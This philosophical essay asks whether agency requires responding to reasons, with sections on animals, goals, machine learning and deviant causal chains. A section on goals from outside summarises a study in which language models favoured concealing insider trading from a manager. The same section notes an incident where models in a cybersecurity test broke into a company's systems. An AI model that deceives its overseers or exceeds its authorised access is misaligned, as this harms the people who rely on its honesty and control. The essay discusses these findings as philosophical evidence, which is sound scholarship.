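Another set of slides, *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, raises the objection that spiders may have intentions after all, using the example of *Portia labiata*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders. It also quotes the philosopher Denis Buehler, who thinks that many animals flexibly control what they do without having "conceptual intentions", and that spiders very likely lack them. If having an intention requires concepts, then spiders probably don't have any. But if it only requires an inner state that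 sets a target and guides the animal towards it, a stalking spider may well have intentions, in which case it isn't a counterexample to the premise.

A defender of the premise could also deny that the contrast is the same in both cases. When a woman walks to the shops, she may be doing what the spider does and something more, and intentions may explain the extra part. This seems right, but the premise is still false if what the spider does is a more basic kind of action and the spider has no intentions, because then some things can act without being able to act intentionally.

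However, Frankfurt's argument does not refute the claim that agency requires responding to reasons. He argues that we should not explain action with concepts that don't apply to spiders, but this leaves open whether the concept of a reason applies to them.

Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, extends agency to much simpler organisms. For him, an organism acts when it behaves as a whole in a coordinated way and this behaviour comes from its central capacities, not only from one of its parts. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, can be an agent in this primitive sense without perceiving or believing anything. It can also do better or worse at things like feeding and escaping, by standards that Burge calls "natural norms". These norms apply to the paramecium even though it has no idea of them.

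So we have to choose between denying that such creatures are agents and using "reason" in a way that lets them have reasons.

We could deny that spiders are agents. Davidson came close to this, since he thought that only creatures with language have the beliefs and desires that his theory requires. Spiders would then no longer be counterexamples to the necessity claim, but we would also have to deny that cats and babies are agents. The claim would be much less interesting too, because it is hardly surprising that something which has beliefs, makes plans and can talk about them also responds to reasons. And we would still need a word for what a spider does when it moves its own legs, as opposed to when a boy pulls them.

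We could also use a weaker notion of a reason, but then "agents respond to reasons" would mean little more than that living things tend to do what keeps them alive. Suppose a reason for a creature to do something is any fact that makes doing it good for the creature. Then a puddle is a reason for the spider to go round, and a harmful chemical is a reason for the paramecium to swim the other way. But a drought is also a reason for a plant to close its pores, which it does.

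In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley argues that an animal can have reasons of its own even if it has no concept of them, but she requires more than feedback. The same perception must be able to lead to different responses, depending on what the animal intends. The animal must also be able to separate its means from its ends, so that if one way of getting what it wants fails, it can try another. A cat that hears a mouse may pounce, wait, or, if it has just eaten, ignore the mouse. If the mouse runs under a cupboard, the cat may go round to the other side.

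The cat has reasons on Hurley's account. A paramecium that backs away from every obstacle in the same way does not seem to, and spiders may differ by species. This notion of a reason can apply to animals without being empty, because the same sound can favour different actions depending on what the cat is after. But someone who agrees with Burge that the paramecium acts could accept everything Hurley says about reasons and conclude that some agents don't have any.

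### The argument from control

Frankfurt's own view of what the spider and the human have in common suggests a second argument for the necessity claim. He thought that to tell whether a movement is an action, we have to ask whether the agent is guiding it while it happens, not what caused it. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* develops this view and appeals to the basic intuition that control is necessary for agency.

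A person can guide something without doing anything to it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. He is happy with its speed and direction, so he may never touch the wheel or the brake, but he is in control because he is ready to step in if he needs to. If he fell asleep, the car might take the same path, but he would not be in control of it, because he wouldn't brake or steer away if a child ran into the road.

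We can turn this into an argument:

1. Nothing is an agent unless some of its behaviour is under its control.
2. If behaviour would be the same whatever counted for or against it, then it is not under the agent's control.
3. Therefore, some of an agent's behaviour would be different if different things counted for or against it.

This argument doesn't involve intentions, so it can apply to spiders. A spider controls its legs when it walks, and it would place them differently if the ground were different.

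Frankfurt's story about Jones doesn't conflict with the second premise if we set Black aside, as Fischer and Ravizza did, and look only at Jones's own deliberation. Another worry is that some people are admirably hard to sway. If a woman would not sell her dog at any price, it would still be strange to say that she can't control her refusal.

But things other than money could count for or against giving up the dog. If she had to move permanently into a hospital, she would let her sister have him. If nothing would make her part with him, even his own suffering, we might start to wonder whether she was in control after all. The premise still holds because it requires only that at least one difference in what counts for or against the behaviour would change what she did.

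A more serious gap lies between controlling something and responding to reasons. A car's cruise control opens the throttle on uphill stretches and closes it on downhill ones, so it is sensitive to the slope and, in one ordinary sense, controls the speed. But the slope counts in favour of opening the throttle only if there is a reason to keep the speed constant. The driver has such a reason, perhaps because he wants to arrive by six. If the cruise control has no such reason, then a thing can adjust its behaviour precisely without responding to anything that counts for or against that behaviour. The control argument therefore shows that agents must be sensitive to their circumstances. To show that they must be sensitive to *reasons*, it needs an account of how circumstances come to count for or against what an agent does, and that account would most obviously appeal to the agent's goals.

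### How much is "some extent"?

The necessity claim requires an agent to respond to reasons only "to some extent", which makes it easy to accept but hard to test. Your pupils widen when the light fades, which helps you see. Frankfurt counted this as purposive movement, but you don't guide it. If any useful feedback counts as responding to reasons, then your pupils and a thermostat both respond to reasons, and the claim excludes little besides things that have no such feedback, such as puddles.

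The standard for reasons-responsiveness can just as easily be too high. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, describes reasons-responsiveness as the capacity to think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons. She distinguishes it from the more basic rationality of animals that pursue aims such as food and safety. If all agents needed the explicit capacity, a one-year-old who crawls round a chair to get a ball would not be an agent. Sekatskaya does not draw this conclusion, and she later says that weak responsiveness, which even Pete has, is enough. But that standard is much lower, unless recognising a reason already requires explicit thought.

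Babies are not agents merely because they will grow up to think explicitly about reasons. An embryo will also grow up to do so, if all goes well, and an embryo is not an agent. If the one-year-old is an agent, it must be because of what she can already do, such as going round the chair.

Agency might begin at a threshold, or it might be a matter of degree. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action suggests a rough ranking, from involuntary behaviour, through the goal-directed activity of Frankfurt's spider and then intentional action, to the autonomous action of self-conscious humans. One could turn this ranking into a scale and say that the more a thing responds to reasons, the more of an agent it is.

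Measuring agency by responsiveness to reasons works fairly well when we compare very different creatures. A cat takes more into account than a spider, and a ten-year-old child more than a cat. But there isn't always a single order to put them in. A honeybee can find its way home across fields that would defeat a one-year-old, while the one-year-old can respond to a frown, which the honeybee can't. The scale also gives odd results within a species. Omar, who goes to the game although he knows he ought to rest before his exam, responds to reasons less well than Nadia does, but he is no less an agent.

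A vague threshold with differences of degree above it would avoid this. "Bald" works in a similar way, since there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, and some bald men have less hair than others. Following Burge, we could require that the behaviour belong to the creature as a whole, which excludes your pupils. Following Hurley, we could also require that the creature's response to one thing depend on other things, including what it is trying to do, which excludes the thermostat. Cats and one-year-olds would pass easily, but paramecia probably would not.

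There is some reason to put the threshold here and not lower, since a consideration that counts in favour of something can be outweighed. If a hungry cat stays away from its bowl because a dog is standing next to it, the food still counts in favour of approaching, and the cat will come back when the dog leaves. Something that always produces the same response works more like a trigger. But this argument is about what it takes to respond to *reasons*, and someone who thinks paramecia are agents can accept it while denying that agency requires responding to reasons.

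Even if everyone agreed on the threshold, it would sometimes be hard to tell which animals had reached it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that when desires plausibly explain an animal's behavior, drives, which need not involve representing anything, can sometimes explain it equally well. An animal that seems to be weighing food against danger may be acting on the stronger of two drives. Whether this is an alternative to weighing reasons or the way a simple animal weighs them depends on how much we think weighing requires.

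### Responding to reasons without acting

Even if every agent responds to reasons, it doesn't follow that everything that responds to reasons is an agent. We also respond to reasons when we form beliefs. If you see that the street is wet, you have a reason to believe that it has rained, and you will probably believe it. But you don't usually do anything to believe it, and you couldn't decide to believe that it had stayed dry. According to the encyclopedia's entry on agency, this is a problem for those who say that we control our beliefs and actions in basically the same way, by being responsive to reasons. They overlook the role of intentions, which start and guide what we do.

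Galen Strawson imagined a species, the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and can't behave in any way. They are intelligent, follow the weather closely, and have hopes about what it will do. They could change their minds when the clouds changed. If such creatures are possible, it seems that something can respond to reasons without being an agent.

One might answer that the Weather Watchers perform mental actions. Alfred Mele thinks that making a decision can be an intentional action. When you deliberate about where to go on holiday, you intend to settle the question, even though you don't yet intend to decide on Portugal. If the Weather Watchers try to work out whether it will rain tomorrow, perhaps they act in a similar way. So the example works best if they never try to work anything out and simply find themselves with new beliefs as the sky changes.

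Sekatskaya thinks language models are an actual case of responding to reasons without initiating actions. A model, she says, can analyse a problem deeply in text while initiating nothing. In animals the two abilities occur together, because animals had to look for food and avoid predators long before any of them could think complex thoughts. She concludes that the connection between the two abilities is an accident of evolution and not a conceptual necessity.

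Her conclusion may be right, but a model that only answers prompts is a less clear example than a Weather Watcher, because writing an answer may itself be an action. A librarian who speaks only when spoken to never starts a conversation, but she acts whenever she replies. If the model's replies are like hers, the example shows only that an agent can wait for others to begin. If they aren't, the model may respond to reasons without acting, but then we need to know what the librarian's replies have that the model's lack, and it can't be that she starts conversations, since neither of them does.

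We could make responsiveness sufficient for agency by requiring a thing to respond *by acting*. But this would be circular, since anything that acts is already an agent. To avoid the circle, we would have to say which responses count without using the notion of action, perhaps by requiring it to change its surroundings to fit its goals.

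## Goals as reasons to change the environment

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers hope for sun but are not disposed to bring it about, so they have desires without goals. Goals may therefore be what they would need to be agents. According to the goal claim, goals are also reasons for changing the environment. People can mean different things by this, some much easier to defend than others.

### Direction of fit

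Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record may contain the same words. But if both say "butter" and the man bought margarine, he made a mistake in his shopping, which he can't correct by changing the list, while the detective made a mistake in the record.

A belief should change to match the world, whereas a goal disposes its holder to change the world to match the goal. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit".

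Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with dispositions in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987). On his account, a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist and disposes its holder to change things. If you see that there is no milk in the fridge, you stop believing there is some, but if you wanted there to be milk, you still want it and may go to the shop. For Smith, the role of a desire just is a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

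These are only tendencies. A proud father may go on believing that his son can sing even after hearing him sing badly at many concerts, and people often stop wanting a house once they learn that someone else has bought it.

Smith's *Reason and Desire* (1988) describes the contrast in more normative terms. If the world doesn't fit a person's goal, he writes, that is "ground for changing the world", not for changing her state of mind. If "ground" means a normative reason, then every goal gives its holder a reason by definition. The dispositional version doesn't have this consequence. It explains why you go to the shop, but we need a further argument to show that anything counts in favour of going.

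Goals also differ from desires and intentions. A bride can wish that it hadn't rained yesterday, but she isn't disposed to do anything about it, so it isn't one of her goals. Intentions involve more commitment than desires. A man may want to spend Saturday at the coast and also want to spend it in the mountains, but he can't sensibly intend both. Smithies and Weiss similarly say in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action* that inconsistent desires are not irrational, as long as one doesn't form inconsistent intentions. A cat stalking a mouse has a goal, whether or not it has settled on a plan as people do when they form intentions.

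### Three readings of the goal claim

Schroeder's *The Humean Theory of Reasons* gives an example in which Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley can't stand being around dancing. The fact that there will be dancing at a party tonight is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away. The party is the same for both, so the difference in their reasons must come from a difference in their psychology.

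We can describe the role of Ronnie's goal in at least three ways:

- The goal is itself a normative reason. That Ronnie aims to dance counts in favour of his going.
- The goal makes other facts into normative reasons. The dancing at the party counts in favour of his going, and it does so because he aims to dance.
- The goal only moves him. It explains why he puts on his shoes and leaves the house, whether or not anything counts in favour of his doing so.

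Schroeder thinks that Ronnie's liking for dancing is part of *why* the dancing is a reason for him, but need not be part of the reason itself. More exactly, he says that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote something she desires. An action promotes an outcome if it makes that outcome more likely than doing nothing would. The dancing at the party helps explain why going would make Ronnie more likely to dance, so it is a reason for him to go.

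Others count everything needed to explain a reason as part of that reason. A review of Schroeder's book *Slaves of the Passions* calls this the "No Background Conditions" view. On this view, if an open café gives you a reason to cross the road only because you want coffee, your wanting coffee is part of the reason. The reviewer is sympathetic to basing reasons on desires but resists Schroeder's arguments against the No Background Conditions view.

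How people deliberate gives some support to Schroeder. When Ronnie wonders whether to go, he thinks about the dancing and the band, and seldom about the fact that he has a goal, just as Sam thought about his drink and not about his beliefs. But this doesn't settle the matter, because people don't always think of everything that counts in favour of what they do.

Schroeder suggests that *all* reasons depend on the agent's psychology, as Ronnie's does. This is the Humean theory of reasons, although Schroeder doubts that Hume held it. The main difficulty is that some reasons seem to apply to everyone. If Katie needs help, that is a reason for anyone to help her, whatever they want. Schroeder answers that to find out what makes something a reason, we should compare people for whom it is a reason with people for whom it isn't. Ronnie's case allows this comparison, but Katie's doesn't, because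 everyone seems to have a reason to help her. He presents this as a defeasible motivation for the theory, and it depends on hoping that all reasons have the same kind of explanation.

The goal claim doesn't depend on the Humean theory, since goals could provide some reasons even if Katie's need provides others. The Humean theory doesn't establish the goal claim by itself either. The philosopher Robertson quotes Bernard Williams's formula that a person has a reason to do something *only if* it would serve one of her motives, which include her aims and ends. This leaves open whether every aim provides a reason.

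### Radio Man

Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't do this to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thought this disposition might help explain why the man turns on a particular radio, but that it gave him no reason to do so, even when turning it on had no drawbacks for him.

Radio Man is disposed to turn radios on, so having them on is one of his goals. If Quinn is right, having a goal isn't enough to give someone a normative reason, or to make other facts into normative reasons for him. For example, the fact that there is a radio upstairs doesn't count in favour of Radio Man's going upstairs.

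A Humean can reply that Radio Man does have a reason, but a very weak one. We often say "there's no reason to do that" when we mean that there is no reason worth acting on. Smithies and Weiss use this reply for Davidson's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. They think his yen gives him a reason to drink it, but the prospect of being sick easily outweighs that reason. The reply is less convincing for Radio Man, because there may be nothing to outweigh his reason. Even a very weak reason would then make it sensible for him to spend a free afternoon turning on radios that nobody wants to hear.

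Another Humean reply is that Radio Man doesn't really desire to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss agree, though they don't think that all reasons come from desires. They think he lacks any feeling of attraction to radios' being on, whereas Quinn thought he lacked the belief that turning them on was good in some way. Smithies and Weiss object to Quinn that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it can't form beliefs about what is good. They also argue that Radio Man couldn't give himself a reason merely by irrationally coming to believe that turning on radios had some value.

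Schroeder suggests that someone with a desire finds certain considerations salient. Smithies and Weiss answer that Radio Man might be unable to ignore the thought of radios upstairs and still feel nothing in favour of turning them on. Smith has proposed that Radio Man wouldn't *like* the result. But people can be attracted to things they won't enjoy, such as a retirement that turns out to be boring.

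Smithies and Weiss defend Quinn's verdict that Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios mainly by arguing that a person has a reason only if it would be rational for her, on reflection, to believe that she has it. However long Radio Man reflects, he won't find anything that counts in favor of turning on radios. This principle concerns what is rational from a person's own perspective, so someone who thinks that some reasons are facts a person can't discover won't accept the principle for reasons of that kind. But the verdict on Radio Man is more plausible than the principle and doesn't depend on it.

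If Quinn or Smithies and Weiss are right, desires may still provide reasons, but a mere disposition to bring something about does not. The goal claim would then fail as a claim about normative reasons unless we added something to the definition of a goal, such as a feeling or an evaluation. If we added a feeling, an animal or machine without feelings could pursue its ends very cleverly and still have no reasons of this kind.

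### Pointless aims

Suppose Nora decides to memorise the number plate of every car in her street, though doing so has no point and she sees none in it. Does her decision give her a reason to go outside with a notebook?

Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and later John Broome objected to the idea that adopting an aim gives a person a reason to pursue it. If it did, people could justify doing anything just by deciding to do it, a problem known as "bootstrapping". The objection is stronger with harmful aims. In Anscombe's example, a man operates a pump to poison the people in a house, but it would be strange to say that his aim gives him even a slight reason to keep pumping.

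Humeans can answer that Nora has adopted an aim without acquiring a desire. People can't usually start wanting something just by deciding to, so desire-based reasons don't allow this kind of bootstrapping. Smithies and Weiss hold that only desires that don't rest on other desires or beliefs give reasons. If a man wants to avoid his neighbour because of a paranoid belief, his desire gives him no reason to do so. If his belief is well founded, the desire adds nothing to the reasons he already has.

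This answer keeps the view that desires provide reasons by giving up the idea that every goal does. It also implies that the man at the pump has a reason if he wants the deaths for their own sake, though a Humean can say that much better reasons outweigh it.

Having an aim might also change a person's situation. If Nora bets her brother £50 that she can learn the number plates, she has a reason to learn them, but it comes from the bet, not from her aim. A clearer test is the case of the woman who had equally good reasons to see a film and to go to a concert. Suppose she has decided on the film but hasn't bought a ticket. If her decision were a further reason to see the film, it would be a mistake to change her mind, but it seems perfectly all right for her to go to the concert after all.

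Still, something is wrong with a person who keeps an aim and refuses to do what it requires. Smith imagines someone who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is one, but has no desire to buy that painting. Hume thought that we call desires unreasonable only because of the beliefs behind them. Smith replies that this man's beliefs may be exactly as they should be. His mistake is failing to connect his desires. Someone makes a similar mistake if she believes that it is Tuesday and that the museum closes on Tuesdays, but fails to conclude that the museum is closed.

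Broome's way of explaining the mistake avoids bootstrapping. Compare two principles:

- If you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, then you ought to intend the means.
- You ought to make it the case that, if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you intend the means.

The first principle, together with the fact that Nora intends to learn the number plates, implies that she ought to go outside. The second principle doesn't imply this, because she can also comply with it by giving up her plan. *Reasons for Action* (Esterhazy, 2013) describes the general puzzle that principles of rationality seem to let us derive plainly false claims about people's reasons from harmless premises. The second principle blocks the derivation because it requires only coherence between ends and means, and doesn't imply that anything counts in favour of either.

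Having a goal requires more than coherence between ends and means. A creature that abandoned each goal as soon as it found that the world didn't match it would always be coherent, but it would never do anything. When its bowl was empty, for example, it would stop wanting food. Direction of fit matters because a goal must normally persist long enough to make its holder change something.

Some effective means also don't deserve consideration. Smith notes that he wants money and could get some by killing his wife and collecting the insurance, but he isn't irrational for having no desire to kill her, because his other desires rule this out. So even means-end coherence depends on everything a person wants rather than on each goal separately.

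### Which reading agency needs

If goals only moved their holders, they would not support the necessity claim, because we couldn't use them to work out which circumstances count for or against what an agent does. If goals had to be normative reasons, Radio Man would be a problem, because he is an agent even when he is doing something he has no reason to do. Smithies and Weiss take him to act intentionally. He goes into a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired with explosives.

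The necessity claim therefore needs a weaker version of the idea that goals make other facts into reasons. Given Radio Man's goal, the fact that the switch is at the back of the radio counts in favour of reaching round the back. This doesn't imply that he has any reason to turn the radio on. Smith similarly distinguishes between what someone ought to do given that he already wants other things and what he ought to do without that qualification.

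We can call such facts reasons relative to a goal. They explain why a cat goes round the cupboard after a mouse, without our having to decide whether it is good, all things considered, for the cat to catch it. An opponent might say that these facts aren't normative reasons, since they may not count in favour of anything worth doing. Counting them as reasons does weaken the necessity claim. But Nora, while learning her number plates, would be just as much an agent as Ronnie on his way to the party, and a stronger version of the claim would have to explain what she was responding to when she chose a pencil over a broken pen.

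But even cruise control responds to relative reasons, given the aim of keeping a steady speed. To avoid counting it as an agent, we have to say that the aim belongs to the driver.

### Whose goal is it?

Fred Dretske thought that behaviour counts as action only if something that the system has learned governs it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives Dretske's conditions for an output to be an action:

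- Internal states of some type are correlated with a feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce outputs of that type when it is in those states.
- It learns this partly because the states are correlated with that feature.

A bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good and learns to eat them. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. That state now causes pecking, and it came to do so because it indicated red pellets. A thermostat also has an internal state that indicates cold and turns on the heating, but the thermostat didn't learn this. An engineer built the connection in because people wanted warm rooms.

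Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. The objection is serious for animals. If a jumping spider's way of stalking its prey were entirely innate, Dretske would have to deny that the spider acts when it stalks. Butlin mentions that an agent should perhaps have some independence from the information that went into its original form. He says this isn't enough to defend the learning condition, which he accepts for the sake of argument.

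His own complaint is that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. Training gave it internal patterns that correlated with pandas and caused it to answer "panda". AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Each image came with a correct answer, and AlexNet's answer had no effect on which image came next.

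Reinforcement learning is different because the system receives rewards, and what it does affects the situations that it faces later. Butlin explains this with a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it compares this estimate with what happened, using the formula:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

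R is the reward the agent has just received, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose a robot gets nothing for opening an outer door and 10 points for opening the inner door behind it. All its estimates start at zero, and it corrects each one by half the error. When it first opens the inner door, the error is 10, so that estimate rises to 5. If γ is 0.9, the next time it opens the outer door the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Its estimate for the outer door then rises, although opening that door has never earned points directly. In time the robot opens the outer door because doing so leads to the inner door and its reward.

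Butlin proposes that a system is an agent only if it has come to produce its outputs through a process sensitive in this way to their value as means. He uses this to distinguish goals from functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that did so helped animals survive and reproduce, but it has no goals. A goal belongs to a whole system and explains the system's outputs by how they contribute to later success.

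On this account, whether something has a goal depends on its history. If engineers trained a network to copy the robot's behaviour exactly, by giving it the right answer for each situation, the copy would have no goals of its own. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. This is hard to believe, because if the replica wanted tea and couldn't find the kettle, it would presumably boil water in a pan. Butlin replies that accounts based only on what happens at the moment of action have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from a trained game-player, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. This shows that history can help us tell whose goal something is, but it doesn't rule out other ways of telling.

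### Goals that come from outside

A system that has learned to pursue goals in general might still be pursuing someone else's. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and argues that deceptive behaviour in language models doesn't establish agency. He compares a model to someone reading out a misleading script. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script.

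Shkolnikov had two models play a trading system that had acted on inside information, and measured how strongly they favoured hiding this from a manager. In one comparison, he gave them either a goal and circumstances that made hiding it useful, or both of these plus an explicit strategy for hiding it. Adding the strategy increased the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other.

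Another comparison bears on whether a stated goal makes facts into reasons. Shkolnikov told the models that their objective was to maximise returns, and varied whether concealment would keep the trade's gains or lose them. If the models had been following this objective, it should have made them less inclined to conceal when concealment lost money. With positively worded questions, the objective instead increased both models' preference for concealment, though by less when concealment lost the gains (3 points rather than 12 for one model, and 4 rather than 9 for the other). Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory, because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below his standard.

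He argues more broadly that prompts, training data and the software that keeps running a model can fully explain its deceptive behaviour, so we don't need to suppose that it has an objective of its own. He says the same about an incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The task supplied the objective, and the surrounding software kept calling the models until they met a stopping condition.

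This is a good objection to inferring a model's own goals from its deceptive behaviour, but it doesn't show that a goal from outside can never become the agent's own. A courier delivers a parcel because her employer told her to, and perhaps she would never have thought of it otherwise, but delivering it is still her goal while she is doing it. If a bridge is closed, she looks for another route, and if her child falls ill, she may put off the delivery. Her employer's instruction explains where the goal came from, but we have to refer to her to explain how she pursues it. People also got many of their other goals from evolution and upbringing.

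A goal's origin therefore seems less important than what the goal now does in the system that has it. Someone reading a script aloud would carry on even if the listener already knew the truth, unless the script covered that case. But Shkolnikov's two models preferred concealment more when the manager didn't already know about the inside information, by 33 points in one model and 13 in the other, though the size of the difference depended heavily on the wording of the question. This is evidence that the models were doing more than reading from a script, but it doesn't show whether they had a lasting goal that they would weigh against others, as the courier does.

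### Reasons for having goals

A system can own its goals and be very good at pursuing them without considering whether they are worth pursuing. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that machines should respond to normative reasons for adopting ends, and not only reason about means. They discuss the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who objects to building machines that pursue fixed objectives because people struggle to specify their wants precisely enough. Russell would have machines try to find out what people want while remaining uncertain about it. Wright and Sparks consider this an improvement but point out that people sometimes want things that aren't good. On their view, a machine that finds sophisticated means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent.

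Their proposal is about how to design intelligent machines, and it would be too demanding as a condition of agency. The cat acts without asking whether mice are worth chasing. Radio Man sees nothing good about turning on radios, but he still acts when he turns them on. People sometimes revise their ends for reasons, as when someone takes up running because her doctor recommends it. But the new end is often partly a means to an older one, such as staying healthy, and we can then ask what reason she has for wanting that.

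Philosophers disagree about whether such questions always have an answer. Smithies and Weiss think that our most basic desires are neither rational nor irrational. They compare these desires to perceptions, which give us reasons to believe things although we don't have perceptions for reasons. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, asks whether we can give reasons to criticise even intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. He rejects the answer he gave in his earlier book *The Moral Problem* and looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent. If Smithies and Weiss are right, even ideally rational people would have some ends they didn't adopt for reasons. Requiring agents to respond to reasons for all their ends would then imply that there are no agents.

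## Acting for a reason and merely having one

Someone's goals can make a fact a reason for her to do something, yet that reason may play no part in why she does it. Suppose Priya wants to lose weight and believes that cycling would help, but cycles to work only because her car is at the garage. She has a reason to cycle, but it isn't the reason she is cycling. When she gets the car back on Friday, she will drive again, though she will want to lose weight just as much.

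Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" is about the difference between acting for a reason and merely having one. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, many philosophers were convinced before the paper appeared in 1963 that reasons could not be causes. They thought that if Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, his decision explained his kneeling without causing it. One of them, A. I. Melden, discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden thought that we understand what the driver is doing once we see it as signalling, and that causes are irrelevant to this understanding.

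Davidson agreed that giving a reason often explains an action by redescribing it, but objected that this doesn't tell us why a driver raised his arm. The driver might be coming up to a turn and know that he ought to signal and how to do it, but raise his arm at that moment to wave to a friend. He has a reason to raise his arm and does so, but he isn't signalling.

### Davidson's answer

For Davidson, a person who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles and passing whims. Together the attitude and belief "rationalise" the action, meaning that they show what she saw in it. Suppose Priya wants to lose weight and believes that cycling will help. This attitude and belief rationalise her cycling whether or not her car is at the garage.

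Davidson also requires that the attitude and the belief cause the action. Priya's case lacks this causal link, so we can say that she cycled and that she wanted to lose weight, but not that she cycled because she wanted to lose weight.

The causal condition also explains how people can be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson imagines someone who is poisoning Charles and wants both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely say he is acting to spare Charles pain and be mistaken. Both motives make sense of the poisoning, so that can't be what he is wrong about. On the causal account, he is wrong about which motive is causing him to act.

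Davidson's opponents had several arguments against treating reasons as causes, and he answered them in turn:

- Wants and beliefs are states, and only events can be causes. Davidson replied that we often cite states as causes, as when a bridge collapses because of a structural defect. There is usually a suitable event as well, such as the driver's noticing that his turn is coming up.
- A cause must be logically distinct from its effect, but we describe actions in terms of their reasons. Davidson replied that we often describe events in terms of their causes. If we say that an injured man was burned, we mention what caused the injury, and the burning still caused it.
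- Causes require laws, and no law says what everyone will do when threatened. Davidson replied that we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. There must be a law covering the case, but it may use quite different terms, perhaps physical ones.

Davidson also argued indirectly that anyone who denies that reasons are causes must give another account of the "because" in "she did it because she wanted to lose weight", and he thought that nobody had done so. This is a challenge to his opponents, so its force depends on how well their alternatives work.

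### The climber and the wild pigs

Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief rationalise letting go and cause his hands to open, so he meets both of Davidson's conditions. But he doesn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a "deviant causal chain". Davidson said that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", but he despaired of spelling out what that way was.

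The philosopher Bill Brewer traces the problem to the link between the reason and the action it favours. The climber's belief and desire cause him to let go, but not because they give him a reason to. A sudden memory of an old accident might have unnerved him just as badly, though it would have given him no reason to do anything.

In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil distinguishes cases like the climber's from cases where the causal chain goes wrong after the person has acted. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired for a reason and killed the man he wanted to kill, but he didn't kill him intentionally.

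A natural suggestion is that events must go roughly as the agent planned, and the gunman had no plan involving pigs. Keil points out that events always differ a little from what we planned, and that no plan covers every detail. If the gunman had aimed at the victim's heart and hit his lung, the killing would still have been intentional. So we have to decide how much difference is too much, which makes the boundary vague. That may not be a serious problem, because "intentionally" is vague too.

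This suggestion doesn't help with the climber, since people don't plan how their intentions will move their hands. Adding an intention to his belief and desire doesn't help either. The climber might form the intention to let go now, be horrified at himself, and lose control of his hands before he can carry it out.

### Repairing the causal account

One repair requires that the intention cause the movement directly, without anything like nervousness in between. But in ordinary action, signals in the brain, spine and arm also come between the two. If a surgeon bridges a woman's damaged nerve with a tiny radio transmitter, her intention to wave reaches her arm by a very unusual route, but she still waves on purpose. So the climber's nervousness can't make the movement unintentional merely by being an extra step.

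Alvin Goldman thought that philosophers could leave the details to neurophysiologists, who would discover how wants and beliefs normally produce actions. Keil doubts that they could discover the distinction we are looking for. He draws a comparison with the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wants them. Similarly, the climber's body need not have malfunctioned, since fear normally makes people's hands shake.

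Other philosophers look at what happens during the movement. On Frankfurt's view, an agent guides her action while it is going on, which excludes the climber because he isn't guiding his hands. Alfred Mele describes imaginary agents whose motor system shuts down whenever anything interferes with its normal guidance, so that fright could never make them do what they intended. He admits that he is stipulating this and leaves open whether humans are built that way. Wu, in *Experts and Deviants*, argues that theories of action have neglected attention, and that the link between intention and attention explains why cases like the climber's are deviant. Roughly, someone who intends to pick up a cup attends to its handle and uses what she sees to direct her hand, whereas the climber's fright opens his hands without his attention directing them.

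Guidance is a good way to tell actions from mere movements, but not to identify which reason an action was done for. Priya steers, brakes and changes gear just as skilfully whether she is cycling to lose weight or because she has no car.

### Sensitivity to the reason

A third repair does better here by requiring that what a person does be sensitive to the content of her reason. She must be such that she would have acted differently if she had wanted something else, or had believed that a different action would get her what she wanted. The climber fails this test, since his trembling hands would have opened even if he had known that the rope was fastened to his hips. Priya's cycling isn't sensitive to her wish to lose weight either. She would still cycle to work this week if she learned that cycling had no effect on her weight.

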